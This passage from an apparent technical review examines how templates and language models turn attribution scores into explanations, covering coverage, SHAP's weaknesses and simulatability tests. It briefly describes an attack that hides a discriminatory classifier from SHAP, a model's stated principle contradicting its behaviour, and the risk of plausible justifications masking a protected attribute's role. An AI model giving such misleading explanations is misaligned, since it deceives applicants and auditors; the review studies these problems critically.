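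Length restrictions further limit how many features the text mentions. Cedro and Martens allowed their language models five sentences, which usually left room for four or five features. Their multi-sentence template also produced five sentences for the applicant, but one stated the prediction, leaving four for the features.

Fixed wording fits more features into the same number of words. The template uses about 20 words per feature, so a 250-word limit would allow around 12, enough for every feature in Cedro and Martens's version of German Credit. XAIstories' text uses nearly 40 words per feature because it also includes a comment on each value and a possible reason for its effect, so it would reach the limit after six or seven features.

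This extra material can make a text seem more complete than its list of features would suggest. In Kim and colleagues' tests on tabular data, a language model acting as judge gave TalkToModel's template answers 0.26 for informativeness and a plain language model's answers 0.81. The judge rated how much relevant content each answer contained, not how many drivers it mentioned.

To shorten a text, a template generator drops the feature with the smallest score, whereas a language model can drop the one that is hardest to fit into the narrative, which is often a surprising feature.

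### Predictions with many small causes

Suppose the diabetes classifier has eight features, and each raises a patient's predicted risk by 0.05, so that together they raise it from the base value of 0.20 to 0.60. A text that names three of them has a feature coverage of 100% for k = 3, but an attribution coverage of only 3/8, or 38%. The three features would bring the risk to 0.35. If the clinic treats patients whose risk is above 0.50, the text doesn't explain why this patient is one of them.

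Both kinds of generator fail here. The template would rank one feature first and another second, although all eight are equally important. A language model would probably write a connected story about three causes, which could make them seem sufficient. The choice of those three is also arbitrary, because a tiny change in the scores could replace them all. Two nearly identical patients could therefore receive explanations with no feature in common.

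Language models show a similar pattern when they explain their own decisions. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) reports tests in which models cited three features as the main reasons for a decision. In an advisor-recommendation task with 18 client features, at least one uncited feature often mattered more than the weakest cited one. On average, though, the cited features and the strongest uncited ones had similar scores. Each score came from only three trials, so some of these reversals may be noise, but the result suggests that several different lists of three features would have been about equally good.

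A short text can handle such a case by grouping the features: "Each of the eight measurements raised the predicted risk by about 5 percentage points." When the scores are less even, the text can name the largest and add up the others, for example "Five other features raised the risk by a further 12 percentage points, and two lowered it by 9." The text should give both totals, because a net figure of 3 points would hide most of the effect.

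Code should write the sentence that gives the unnamed features' combined score, because Burton and colleagues' small language models were worst at describing groups of unnamed features. Newer models would do better, but a program that already has the scores can easily add them up.

### Coverage in the rejection letters

Van den Bulck and colleagues used k = 3 for their rejection letters. The table shows how often the letters mentioned the top three features and how often they mentioned the other features the classifier used, which the study calls secondary features. Like the accuracy figures, these rates come from letters written with the protected attributes in the prompt.

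| Model | Top three mentioned, German Credit | Top three mentioned, all four datasets | Secondary features mentioned, all four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.7% | 99.9% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 99.9% | 2.5% |
| Mistral Large | 98.3% | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 94.7% | 97.0% | 4.8% |
| Ministral 14B | 91.0% | 94.3% | 12.7% |

Mentioning a feature is much easier than describing it correctly. Ministral mentioned 94% of the top features but got only 76% of the signs right. The three larger models omit so few of the top three features that coverage hardly distinguishes them.

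German Credit was the worst dataset for both small models. Ministral left out 27 of the 300 top features in its 100 letters, so up to 27 applicants received a letter that omitted at least one main factor. The study gives no reason for the omissions. The models may sometimes have skipped features that were hard to explain, since German Credit also had the lowest sign accuracy, but nobody has tested this.

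The share of secondary features that the letters mention depends on how many the dataset has. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned an average of about 1.2 of the 14 secondary features in German Credit (8%) and about 0.6 of the three in the law school data (20%). The law school letters therefore had the higher share even though they mentioned fewer secondary features.

Models tended to mention secondary features that looked good for the person. In the law data, letters mentioned undergraduate grades 45% of the time when they were above the average for accepted applicants and 25% of the time when they were below it. This may soften a rejection, but it gives a skewed picture of the application. Without a score, the model also had no evidence that good grades had helped. A value can count in the opposite direction from how it sounds, as "critical" credit histories do in German Credit.

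Other content takes up some of the same 250 words. In 38% of letters to non-white law applicants and 12% of letters to white applicants, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that the applicant's gender and race had played no role in the decision. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the share fell from 38% to 10%. Letters with this disclaimer mentioned 10.7% of the secondary features, compared with 23.6% for letters without it.

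For non-white applicants, the share of secondary features mentioned was 28.0% when the prompt left out race and gender and 14.7% when it included them. Van den Bulck and colleagues attribute this drop to the disclaimers, but their figures suggest that disclaimers explain only part of it. Including race and gender made disclaimers 30 percentage points more common, and the share was about 13 points lower when there was a disclaimer. That would lower the average by about 4 points, but it fell by 13.

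The harm is also smaller than it looks from these percentages. The share of the three secondary features mentioned fell from 28.0% to 14.7%, a loss of 0.4 features per letter, and the letters still covered all of the top three. Since the models had no scores for the secondary features, some of the lost sentences may have been wrong. The unequal treatment is still a problem, because two applicants with the same data could get different amounts of explanation depending on their race.

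### Explingo's completeness grade

Zytek and colleagues' Grader checks more than whether a feature appears in the text. It compares the text with the list of features in the prompt and gives one of three marks:

| Mark | What the text contains |
|---|---|
| 0 | One or more features are missing |
| 1 | All features are present, but at least one value or direction is missing |
| 2 | All features are present, with their values and directions |

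The system asks GPT-4o for the mark five times, takes the average and doubles it to get a score out of 4. A text that misses one feature out of ten loses as many points as a text that misses all ten. An average such as the 3.51 for texts based on a single hand-written example is hard to interpret, because it could mean that a quarter of the texts lacked a value or direction, or that one in eight lacked a whole feature.

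The Grader marks completeness separately from correctness. The Explingo Narratives text for the 22-year-old could get full marks for completeness because it gives every value and some direction for every feature, although at least two of the directions are wrong. The multi-sentence template's text would get 0 for completeness because it omits her sex, although everything in it matches the scores.

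An early version of the Grader often failed to notice when a feature was missing altogether. Zytek and colleagues fixed this by telling it to go through the features one at a time. The final version agreed with people on 48 of 50 test texts and caught all 18 that lacked a feature. Both disagreements were complete texts that it marked as 1. But the researchers had adjusted the prompt until it did well on these same 50 texts, so it might do worse on new ones.

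Explingo also rewards short texts. A text scores 4 for conciseness if it stays within a set number of words per feature and 0 if it is at least twice that length, with a sliding scale in between. With four features and a limit of 10 words each, 40 words would score 4 and 60 words would score 2. The limit depends on the number of features in the prompt, not the number in the text, so leaving one out makes a high conciseness score easier to get, and the completeness score has to counteract this.

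When Zytek and colleagues gave the task to a small model with 7 billion parameters, it scored 3.81 for conciseness and 3.91 for fluency, but only 1.64 for completeness. A hospital that judged the texts only by how well they read would not have noticed the missing information.

### NEURON: coverage by weight

Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, measured attribution coverage in a system for intensive-care patients with acute heart failure. The data cover about 13,000 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records. The classifiers use 18 features, such as age, blood pressure, urine output and the use of certain drugs, to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. They also use features that represent how the patient's conditions are related, derived from SNOMED CT, a standard vocabulary of medical terms.

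To explain a prediction, NEURON first computes SHAP scores. Ordinary code then writes the sections that list the main drivers and the patient's values, including whether each value is abnormal and whether it raised or lowered the prediction. A language model, Qwen2.5 14B, receives these sections along with medical background, related SNOMED CT terms and the patient's clinical notes. It writes an explanation with a section for each kind of evidence and a final paragraph that combines them.

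Averaged over 30 runs, the explanations covered 94.2% of the attribution. This is a good result but a narrow one, for three reasons.

The researchers kept the patient's data fixed and regenerated the explanation for each run, so the runs apparently concern a single stay. The features mentioned hardly changed between runs, so most of the variation in coverage probably came from the comparison scores, which the researchers recalculated each time with slightly different results. The figure shows that the system is consistent for one patient, but it doesn't show whether the system would do as well for others.

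The total also excludes features with scores below 0.01 and the embeddings (numerical representations) of the SNOMED CT terms. Leaving out the embeddings is understandable because they can't be sensibly explained to a clinician, but the classifier still uses them. If the excluded features carried a quarter of all the attribution, the text would cover about 71% of the full total.

Finally, the language model did not have to select the drivers, because code had already listed them in the prompt. NEURON is therefore evidence for combining the two kinds of generator rather than for language models alone. The final paragraph, which the model wrote more freely and which might be all that a busy clinician reads, covers far fewer features. In a printed example, it mentions only three of the 18: blood urea nitrogen (a sign of kidney trouble), urine output and blood oxygen.

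Chandrasekaran and colleagues also applied a stricter test, based on Explingo's, which counts a feature only if the text gives its name, value and direction correctly. The result was 72%. Part of the difference from 94% comes from missing or wrong details, and part may come from the weighting, since omitting a minor feature lowers the total only slightly when large scores dominate it.

The stricter test matters because a false statement can raise plain coverage. A smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, wrote in some explanations that the patient was receiving dobutamine and dopamine, two heart drugs the patient had not been given. Both drugs are features in the table, so each would count as a mention.

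### How much a text should cover

An explanation can cover every feature by listing every score, but then it only reproduces the table it was meant to replace. A language model rated how well two versions of NEURON's output would help a clinician make sense of the prediction, on a scale from 0 to 1. It gave the written list of SHAP scores 0.27 and the narrative 0.79. No clinicians took part, so this is weak evidence about real readers. Cedro and Martens chose their five-sentence limit partly because earlier research found that people often prefer explanations of medium length.

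The EU's AI Act doesn't require an explanation to mention every driving feature either. Van den Bulck and colleagues note that it gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to learn "the main elements of the decision taken", but the Act does not specify how many.

Attribution coverage can overstate how much an omission loses, because it treats overlapping features as if each carried separate information. In the worked example for CrystalCandle, LinkedIn's template generator, the dropped sentence about viewers accounted for a quarter of the attribution, so coverage was 75%. But a salesperson who had read the sentence about views would have learned almost nothing more from the one about viewers.

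A fixed k is a poor compromise because predictions depend on different numbers of features. A developer could instead have the program add features until they cover, say, 80% of the attribution, then summarise the rest in one sentence. The diabetes patient whose risk depended on glucose and BMI would need two features. The 22-year-old would need three, going by the five scores listed for her. The patient with eight equal causes would need seven, or a single sentence about all eight. The same rule works for templates and language-model prompts.

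Some features deserve a mention however small their scores. The applicant's sex has a nonzero score, which shows that the classifier used it to judge her credit risk, and someone investigating discrimination would want to know that. A program that ranks features by size could reasonably leave it out, because it accounts for less than a tenth of the attribution listed for her. The template omitted it and XAIstories played it down. A lender could prevent both by having code add a fixed sentence whenever a protected attribute has a nonzero score.

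## Whether a text that matches the scores also matches the model

A refused loan applicant wants to know what the classifier did, and the attribution scores are only one account of that. An attribution method such as SHAP first turns the classifier's behaviour into scores, and a generator then turns the scores into sentences. Rank, sign and value accuracy test only the second step, so they measure whether a text is faithful to the scores. A text is faithful to the model if it matches what the classifier computes.

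If the scores misrepresent the model, the text generated from them will too, whether it comes from a template or a language model. For example, if SHAP gives a patient's glucose too small a share of the prediction, a template copies that share exactly, and a language model may add a reason why glucose hardly mattered. Adding up the scores won't reveal the error, because SHAP's scores sum to the prediction however it divides the total.

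### Correlated features share the credit

The diabetes patient's predicted risk rose from a base value of 0.20 to 0.70, and SHAP gave glucose 0.35 and BMI 0.15. Suppose the clinic's table lists glucose twice, in two different units, and the predictions stay the same. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, show that such a duplicate can change every score. Their formula gives these results for the patient:

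| Feature | One glucose column | Two glucose columns |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose, first unit | 0.35 | 0.167 |
| Glucose, second unit | – | 0.167 |
| BMI | 0.15 | 0.167 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In each order, the first glucose column added gets all the credit for glucose, and the other gets none. BMI's score rises because BMI adds 0.20 when it comes after glucose and only 0.10 when it comes before, and a second glucose column increases the share of orders in which BMI comes after at least one glucose column from half to two thirds. All three features now tie, so a template that names only the top feature could name BMI.

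This calculation estimates each prediction from patients whose known values match this patient's. Kumar and colleagues call this version conditional, and they call the shortcut of filling in the unknown columns from other patients interventional. The interventional version gives zero to any column that the classifier ignores, so an unused duplicate doesn't distort the scores. But it creates patients who can't exist, such as one with high glucose in one unit and normal glucose in the other. The training data had no such rows, so the classifier's predictions for them may be meaningless, yet those predictions affect the scores.

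A dishonest lender could exploit SHAP's use of artificial rows to compute its scores. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack in which a classifier discriminates against real applicants but behaves fairly on the artificial rows. The scores then make the classifier look fair, and so would any text that reported them correctly.

The choice of version also affects whether a lender can safely add a sentence to the letter about every protected attribute with a nonzero score. With conditional scores, sex could get a nonzero score merely because it helps to predict another feature that the classifier uses. The lender would then wrongly tell the applicant that the classifier had used her sex. Interventional scores avoid this error, but they give sex a zero even if the classifier uses a close substitute instead.

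Correlation between features may also explain why some scores have an unexpected sign. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) trained LightGBM, a classifier made of many decision trees, to predict whether borrowers from the US company LendingClub would repay. According to SHAP, a higher interest rate raised the predicted chance of repayment. Riskier borrowers usually pay higher rates, but the classifier also had each loan's credit grade, which probably carried most of the information about risk. A letter could truthfully tell a borrower that their high interest rate had counted in their favour, but the borrower would understandably find this confusing.

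Exact duplicates are easy to handle. Treating the two glucose columns as one feature when computing the scores restores the values of 0.35 and 0.15. Interest rate and credit grade are harder because they overlap without being identical. A developer has to decide how similar two features must be to count as one, and that decision changes the explanation.

Interactions between features cause another problem, even when the features are independent. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies its features, each of which averages zero. If one person's values are 10 and 0.1, the prediction is 1 and each feature gets a score of 0.5, although the first value is extreme and the second is close to average. A sentence calling the two features equally important would match the scores but tell the reader little about how the model works.

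### The choice of baseline

A SHAP score explains why a prediction differs from the base value, which is the average prediction for a comparison group, so the score depends on which group is used. Suppose a linear model adds 1 percentage point to the predicted risk of default for each year that a borrower is younger. If the bank compares a 30-year-old with all applicants, whose average age is 35, age gets a score of +0.05. If it compares them with first-time borrowers, whose average age is 25, age gets −0.05. Both scores are correct, but the bank's letter would tell the borrower that their age had counted against them in the first case and helped them in the second.

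Kumar and colleagues argue that people ask for explanations because they expected a different outcome. The average prediction may not be one that anyone expected, or even one that the model gives to any real person. A refused applicant probably wants to be compared with applicants the bank accepted.

The prompts for the rejection letters discussed earlier included data for comparing the applicant with approved applicants. But SHAP scores usually use a broader group as the baseline, so a letter that combines the two can contradict itself. For example, it might describe a loan as larger than those of approved applicants when the SHAP score shows that the amount helped the application. The simplest way to avoid this is to compute the scores against the same group that the text mentions.

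Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, defend attribution methods against this criticism. They argue that scores should change with the baseline because different baselines answer different questions. In their view, researchers are at fault only if they leave the baseline unnamed or present one set of scores as the only correct one. Most of the texts about the 22-year-old German Credit applicant fail this standard because they don't name the baseline. A template could meet the standard with one fixed sentence, such as "These figures compare you with the average applicant."

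### Different methods, different drivers

Even with an agreed baseline, another attribution method may give high scores to different features. One simple method removes each feature in turn and records how far the prediction falls. For the patient with two glucose columns, removing either one does not change the prediction, because the other still supplies the information. Both glucose columns therefore score zero and BMI scores 0.20, so a text based on these scores would attribute the risk to BMI alone.

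SHAP and LIME can also disagree because they measure different things. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with one feature, x, whose output is 2 − (x − 1)². A person with x = 1 gets the highest possible output, 2, while the average output is 0, so SHAP gives x a score of +2. LIME fits a straight line near x = 1, where the curve is flat, and would find almost no effect. A person who read that x had raised their output by 2 might try to increase x further, which would lower the output.

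Such disagreements are common. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) also reports disagreements on Compas, the criminal-risk data that Cedro and Martens used.

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) asked 25 practitioners what they count as a disagreement between explanations. They mentioned different top features, a different order and opposite signs, but not different numerical values, since they expect each method to have its own scale. An explanation text also reports top features, order and direction, so the disagreement remains when scores are put into words, but a reader who sees only one text can't tell that another method would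 have produced a different one.

Some critics believe that Shapley values themselves are at fault. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports that a feature can be irrelevant to a prediction and still get a nonzero score, or be relevant and get zero. A feature is relevant here if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values are enough to fix the prediction. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for yes-or-no functions with any number of variables, an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one.

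Suppose a bank approves anyone who has a guarantor or has no other loan. Half of all applicants have a guarantor, and half, independently, have another loan. For an applicant with both, the guarantor is enough for approval, so the other loan makes no difference. But SHAP gives the guarantor +0.375 and the loan −0.125, because learning about the loan before the guarantor would lower the chance of approval from 75% to 50%.

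The loan counted against this applicant in comparison with the average applicant, but paying it off would not have changed the decision. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) argues that such results arise because SHAP uses every possible set of features, including sets that should not count. Sarpong and Commey reply to critics in general that asking which method is correct usually makes no sense, because each method follows from different assumptions.

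Their reply is reasonable for researchers, who can report their assumptions and choose a method to suit their question. An applicant reads only one text and will probably take "your other loan counted against you" as advice to pay it off. If the bank means the text to help applicants get a different decision, it should test the suggested change on the classifier before putting it in a letter.

Correct feature scores describe only the model they were computed for. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, generated 10,000 credit scores from a formula with four features and trained five kinds of model on them, all with low error. According to SHAP, every model relied most on credit inquiries and second most on credit history, as the formula does, but two gave delinquencies more weight than credit utilisation, the reverse of the formula. Li concludes that no single explanation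 is enough. The differences were small, though, and each set of SHAP scores could be correct for its own model. A bank that replaced one accurate classifier with another might still have to give the same applicant different reasons.

### Language models that never see the scores

A developer could skip the attribution method, give a language model the patient's data and the classifier's prediction, and ask for an explanation. There are then no scores for the text to match. The text may still match the classifier, but only if the language model correctly guesses how the classifier weighed the features.

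Zhu and colleagues tested this with a classifier that predicted deaths in intensive care. They gave the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 data from each patient's first 24 hours and the predicted risk. Llama's explanations had an average overlap of 0.171 with the three features that had the largest SHAP scores, and half of them named none of the three. Their average plausibility was 0.671 on a scale from 0 to 1. The explanations looked fairly sensible but mostly gave reasons other than the classifier's.

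The researchers also split the task into four steps: interpreting the data, applying clinical guidelines, considering possible diagnoses and writing the explanation. The texts then drew on guidelines far more (0.762 against 0.143) and were slightly more plausible, at 0.700. Their overlap with the SHAP features fell to 0.077. Improving the medical reasoning may have moved the texts further from the classifier, which doesn't follow guidelines, but the uncertainty ranges for the two SHAP figures overlap.

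These results come from 14 cases and one very small model. Plausibility was scored automatically, without clinicians. The language model and the classifier also seem to have received different data, because Zhu and colleagues removed implausible values from the prompts but kept the classifier's original inputs. After this cleaning, blood pressure was missing from 85% of the test records and lactate from 82%, although lactate was one of the classifier's most influential features. Some of the low overlap may therefore be due to missing information rather than poor guesses.

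Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, distinguished between a language model reporting scores it is given and explaining a classifier unaided. They trained a logistic regression and XGBoost, another classifier made of decision trees, on 24 features of LendingClub loans, then tested three language models on 500 loans.

In the first task, the prompt listed the features in order of importance and the language models had to return the list unchanged. They did so in all but one of 3,000 outputs. The exception changed a feature about late payments "in Past 2 Years" to "in Past 2 Months". This is a good result, but the task was very easy because the models wrote no sentences and didn't have to report any directions, where most of the serious errors in rejection letters occurred.

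In the second task, the prompt gave the borrower's data and the predicted risk, and the language model had to name the four most important features. The table shows the average share it got right with zero and with two examples in the prompt.

| Language model | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
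| GPT-4-turbo | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Choosing four of the 24 features at random would give 0.17. Without examples, three of the six results are well below that, so general knowledge about credit made those guesses worse than chance. The examples helped more with the logistic regression, probably because it uses the same weights for every borrower, so two cases already show which features tend to matter.

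For the logistic regression, Geng and colleagues calculated the reference scores by multiplying each weight by the borrower's value, without subtracting an average. Unless they had centred the features beforehand, these scores compare each borrower with someone whose income, credit score and other values are all zero. Some of the apparent errors may therefore come from this unrealistic baseline.

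Stronger language models would probably guess better, but the prompt doesn't contain enough information to determine how the classifier weighs the features. Two classifiers that weigh them differently can predict the same risk for the same borrower. A language model that could run the classifier could compute attributions instead of guessing them, by changing one value at a time and checking how the predicted risk changes.

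### When the language model makes the prediction

A language model can also act as the classifier, reading an applicant's data and estimating the risk itself. It then explains its own prediction, so it might have information that an outside explainer lacks. Results from this set-up don't show how well language models explain a random forest's predictions.

In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) had four open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters predict bankruptcy, loan repayment and the expiry of finance licences. They asked each model whether a feature had a positive, neutral or negative impact, then compared the answer with SHAP scores for the same model's predictions. When the prompt also asked for a reason, the answers matched SHAP for 29% to 57% of the features, depending on the model. Random answers would match a third of the time.

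The test may understate what the models could report about themselves. The prompt contained only a feature's name and a question about its impact on "the classification task", with no applicant or prediction to explain, so a model could reasonably answer from general knowledge of finance. "Positive" is also ambiguous when the outcome is bankruptcy, since high profits are good for a company but should lower its predicted risk.

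The LendingClub study by AlMarri and colleagues gave more mixed results. In the explanations from all three language models, a higher debt-to-income ratio made repayment less likely. SHAP showed the same pattern in two models' predictions, but it showed that high ratios raised Gemma 2 9B's estimated chance of repayment. The explanations agreed with SHAP on credit grade. The researchers discuss only these two features in detail, too few to estimate how often the explanations are wrong.

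These comparisons also treat SHAP scores as correct, despite the method's faults. To save time, both studies computed the scores from only four random feature orders and a baseline of five typical cases. A mismatch could therefore mean that the language model's description of itself was wrong or that the SHAP scores were imprecise.

### Predicting the next output

A simulatability test doesn't need attribution scores. A reader sees one input and the model's output, then predicts the model's output for a similar input, first without an explanation and then with one. If the explanation describes how the model produces its output, the reader should make fewer mistakes with it.

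A second diabetes patient might have the same BMI as the first but average glucose. A reader who knows that glucose raised the first patient's risk by 35 percentage points would subtract that from the first patient's 70% and expect about 35% for the second. If the classifier gives 30%, the reader is close. A reader told that the first patient's risk was high mainly because of weight would expect little change and be far off. Comparing the reader's prediction with the classifier's output tests both whether the text matches the scores and whether the scores match the model, because the reader would also go wrong if the text correctly reported misleading scores.

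Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied it to 18 language models that explained their own predictions. The seven datasets included heart disease, the Pima diabetes data, breast cancer, income and employees leaving their jobs. Each follow-up question differed from the original in at most two features. For the ordinary tables, each one also came from a real row, which avoids impossible combinations of values. Five language models, most of them also among the 18, acted as the reader.

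The measure is the share of the reader's mistakes that the explanation removes:

Normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a reader gets 70 of 100 predictions right without an explanation and 79 with one, the reader makes 9 fewer errors out of 30, a gain of 30%. Explanations from the 18 models had gains of 11% to 37%, or 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. The average gain was highest on the diabetes data, at 43%, and lowest on a set of moral dilemmas, at 6%.

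This result is more favourable than those of the financial studies, but it doesn't contradict them. Mayne and colleagues asked for an explanation of one decision and checked it against the model's later behaviour. The financial studies mainly asked about features in general and checked the answers against SHAP. Mayne and colleagues also tested mostly newer models. An explanation can help a reader predict a model's behaviour even if it doesn't give every feature the same direction as SHAP.

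Much of the benefit doesn't depend on self-knowledge. The researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer:

| Model making the prediction | Gain with its own explanation | Gain with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
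| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, but another model's explanation gave about nine tenths of the gain. Language models probably share many assumptions about health and income, so one can often explain another. They share fewer with a random forest trained on German loans from the 1970s, as their errors about "critical" credit histories show. The result therefore only weakly supports letting a language model explain such a classifier unaided.

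The averages also hide some bad explanations. For 6% to 15% of the test pairs, depending on the model, an explanation led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. A reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would not swerve.

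*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) uses simulatability to compare attribution scores put into words with explanations that models wrote themselves. The three models tested answered questions about Wikipedia passages, so the attributed features were words and sentences. GPT-5 mini served as the reader and predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows how many percentage points each type of explanation added to GPT-5 mini's accuracy.

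| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template with the most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Template with the most influential words | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Attributions rewritten by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Model's explanation, written after its answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Model's reasoning, written before its answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

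The sentence template helped far more than the smoother rewrite, although both used the same attribution method. The rewriter had to produce one concise sentence, so it may have dropped details that the reader needed. The template with isolated words did not help, which suggests that fixed wording helps only if it includes enough context. For tabular data, this may be a reason to state a feature's value and direction as well as its name.

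Reasoning written before the answer helped most, but some of that gain may come from the reasoning revealing the answer. In one printed example, the reasoning covers the follow-up question directly and includes a statement that the passage doesn't contain the answer. Hong and Roth also trained small models on the explanations to test whether this would teach them to imitate the original models. Reasoning helped in this test too, but the template's advantage did not reliably appear.

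Neither simulatability study compared a template with a language-model text about the same tabular classifier. That experiment would be easy to run on German Credit, since anyone can train a random forest and get its output for any applicant. Readers could see an explanation for one applicant and then predict the forest's decision for another who differs in one or two features. Testing both people and language models as readers would show whether a text that helps GPT-5 mini also helps a loan officer.

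## Whether the text gives a reason for the prediction

A loan officer could learn to predict a classifier's decisions from its explanations and still not know why an applicant's youth makes approval more likely. The attribution scores don't contain that reason. If an explanation gives one, either a language model supplied it from general knowledge or a person wrote it into a template.

### Three meanings of "why"

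A patient who asks why glucose raised her predicted risk of diabetes could be asking about the classifier, her body or the clinic's decision to treat her.

| Kind of reason | Question | Possible answer | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reason | Why does the classifier use glucose this way? | In the training data, women with glucose this high developed diabetes more often | The classifier and its training data |
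| Real-world reason | Why does glucose matter? | High glucose is an early sign that the body is failing to regulate its blood sugar | Medical research |
| Justification | Why is it right to treat her? | Above a risk of 50%, treatment does more good than harm | The clinic's policy and the evidence for it |

A text can answer one of these questions without answering the others. The medical fact about glucose would be true even if the classifier ignored glucose. Even a perfect account of the classifier wouldn't show that the clinic should start treatment at 50% rather than 70%.

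Researchers don't use the word "justification" consistently. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, uses it for an explanation of why a decision is good, which need not describe how anyone reached the decision. *The human-AI relationship in decision-making* (2021) notes that some researchers treat "justification" and "explanation" as synonyms, while others keep them apart or treat justification as part of explanation. The narrow meaning in the table is more useful here because it separates a bank's policy from its classifier's behaviour.

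*Record Sufficiency* (2026) applies the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's scheme for arguments to decision records. In this scheme, an argument has a claim, data that support it, a warrant that links the data to the claim, and backing for the warrant. For the 22-year-old German Credit applicant, the claim is that she is a good credit risk, and the data include her age. The attribution scores show how much each piece of data counted, but they don't include a warrant or backing. A warrant would be something like "young borrowers repay reliably", and its backing would be repayment figures for young borrowers. TalkToModel's template gives the claim and the data but no warrant. Some of the language-model texts about her add warrants, but none gives backing.

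### Where the program keeps its reasons

Early medical expert systems had this problem before the classifiers in this field existed. They followed rules that programmers had written by hand, and they produced explanations by translating those rules into English. Swartout (1981), in *Producing Explanations and Justifications of Expert Consulting Programs*, pointed out that such a translation can describe what a program does but not why it is reasonable, because the code doesn't contain the medical knowledge the programmer used to write the rules. The usual remedy was canned text, a reason that someone had typed in beforehand.

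*XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) described a system that kept the knowledge used to write its code. An automatic programmer received facts about the domain and principles for acting on them. It started from an abstract goal, broke it into smaller steps until it had working code, and recorded how it had arrived at each step.

The test case was a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. The program lowered the dose for patients with high blood calcium. XPLAIN could trace this rule to the fact that calcium and digitalis both make heart cells more likely to fire on their own, which can cause a dangerous rhythm. The code was generated from this medical fact, so the model reason and the real-world reason were the same.

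A random forest stores no medical reasons for an explanation method to find. It separates patients by glucose because doing so sorted the training cases well, and it would do the same if the columns had no names.

Biran and McKeown revived the idea for trained classifiers with a 2014 paper on "justification narratives". In *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions* (2017), they used domain knowledge to generate texts for people with no training in machine learning. In their experiment, the texts helped people judge correctly whether a prediction was accurate. This is a good test because a text that made every prediction sound sensible, including the wrong ones, would fail it even if readers liked it.

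Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, argues that technical explanations often give loan applicants nothing they can act on. People expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, not a description of which neurons fired during the case. A judge who relies on an expert witness must also do more than report the expert's conclusion, and Górski wants the same from a bank that relies on a credit score. The argument draws on legal analysis and experience building such systems, not on tests with applicants.

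Górski accepts that a judge's published reasons may differ from what swayed the judge. This is a serious weakness for a bank that uses a language model, because the model could write a lawful-sounding justification for a refusal even if the applicant's sex had tipped the prediction. A justification therefore can't replace a true account of which features drove the prediction.

Even a correct account of the features does not give applicants everything they need to challenge a decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes four levels of challenge. The strongest appeal to the bank's own ethical principles or to the risk of error it has accepted. Explanations of the model support only the two weakest levels, for example by showing that the decision about a similar applicant would be open to challenge. Evidence that equally accurate models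 disagree about the applicant would support a stronger challenge, but a text that reports only one model's scores cannot contain that evidence.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that the evidence that justifies using a model may differ from what one person needs. A low overall error rate might justify a bank's use of a classifier, but it wouldn't help an applicant find out that the bank had recorded her savings wrongly.

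### The argument for narratives

Cedro and Martens want explanation texts to give reasons, and they think narratives are the way to do it. Their argument has four steps:

1. An explanation should answer why a model made a prediction. A text that answers only what it predicted is a description.
2. A list of features and their scores answers only what.
3. People understand why things happen through narratives, which connect events so that each makes sense in the light of the others.
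4. Explanations of predictions should therefore be narratives.

A list of feature contributions gives only part of the reason for a prediction. An entry such as "Credit amount +0.13" explains why the prediction differs from the average, but not why the credit amount had that effect.

A narrative explains why a feature affects the prediction only if someone puts the reason in. In Cedro and Martens's own model narrative about the 22-year-old, the credit amount pushes the decision towards bad credit, her age is the strongest counterweight, and renting "further softens the initial financial concern". The narrative doesn't explain why youth or renting should count in her favour. It reads far better than the list, but it contains the same information, with the sizes of the effects given less exactly.

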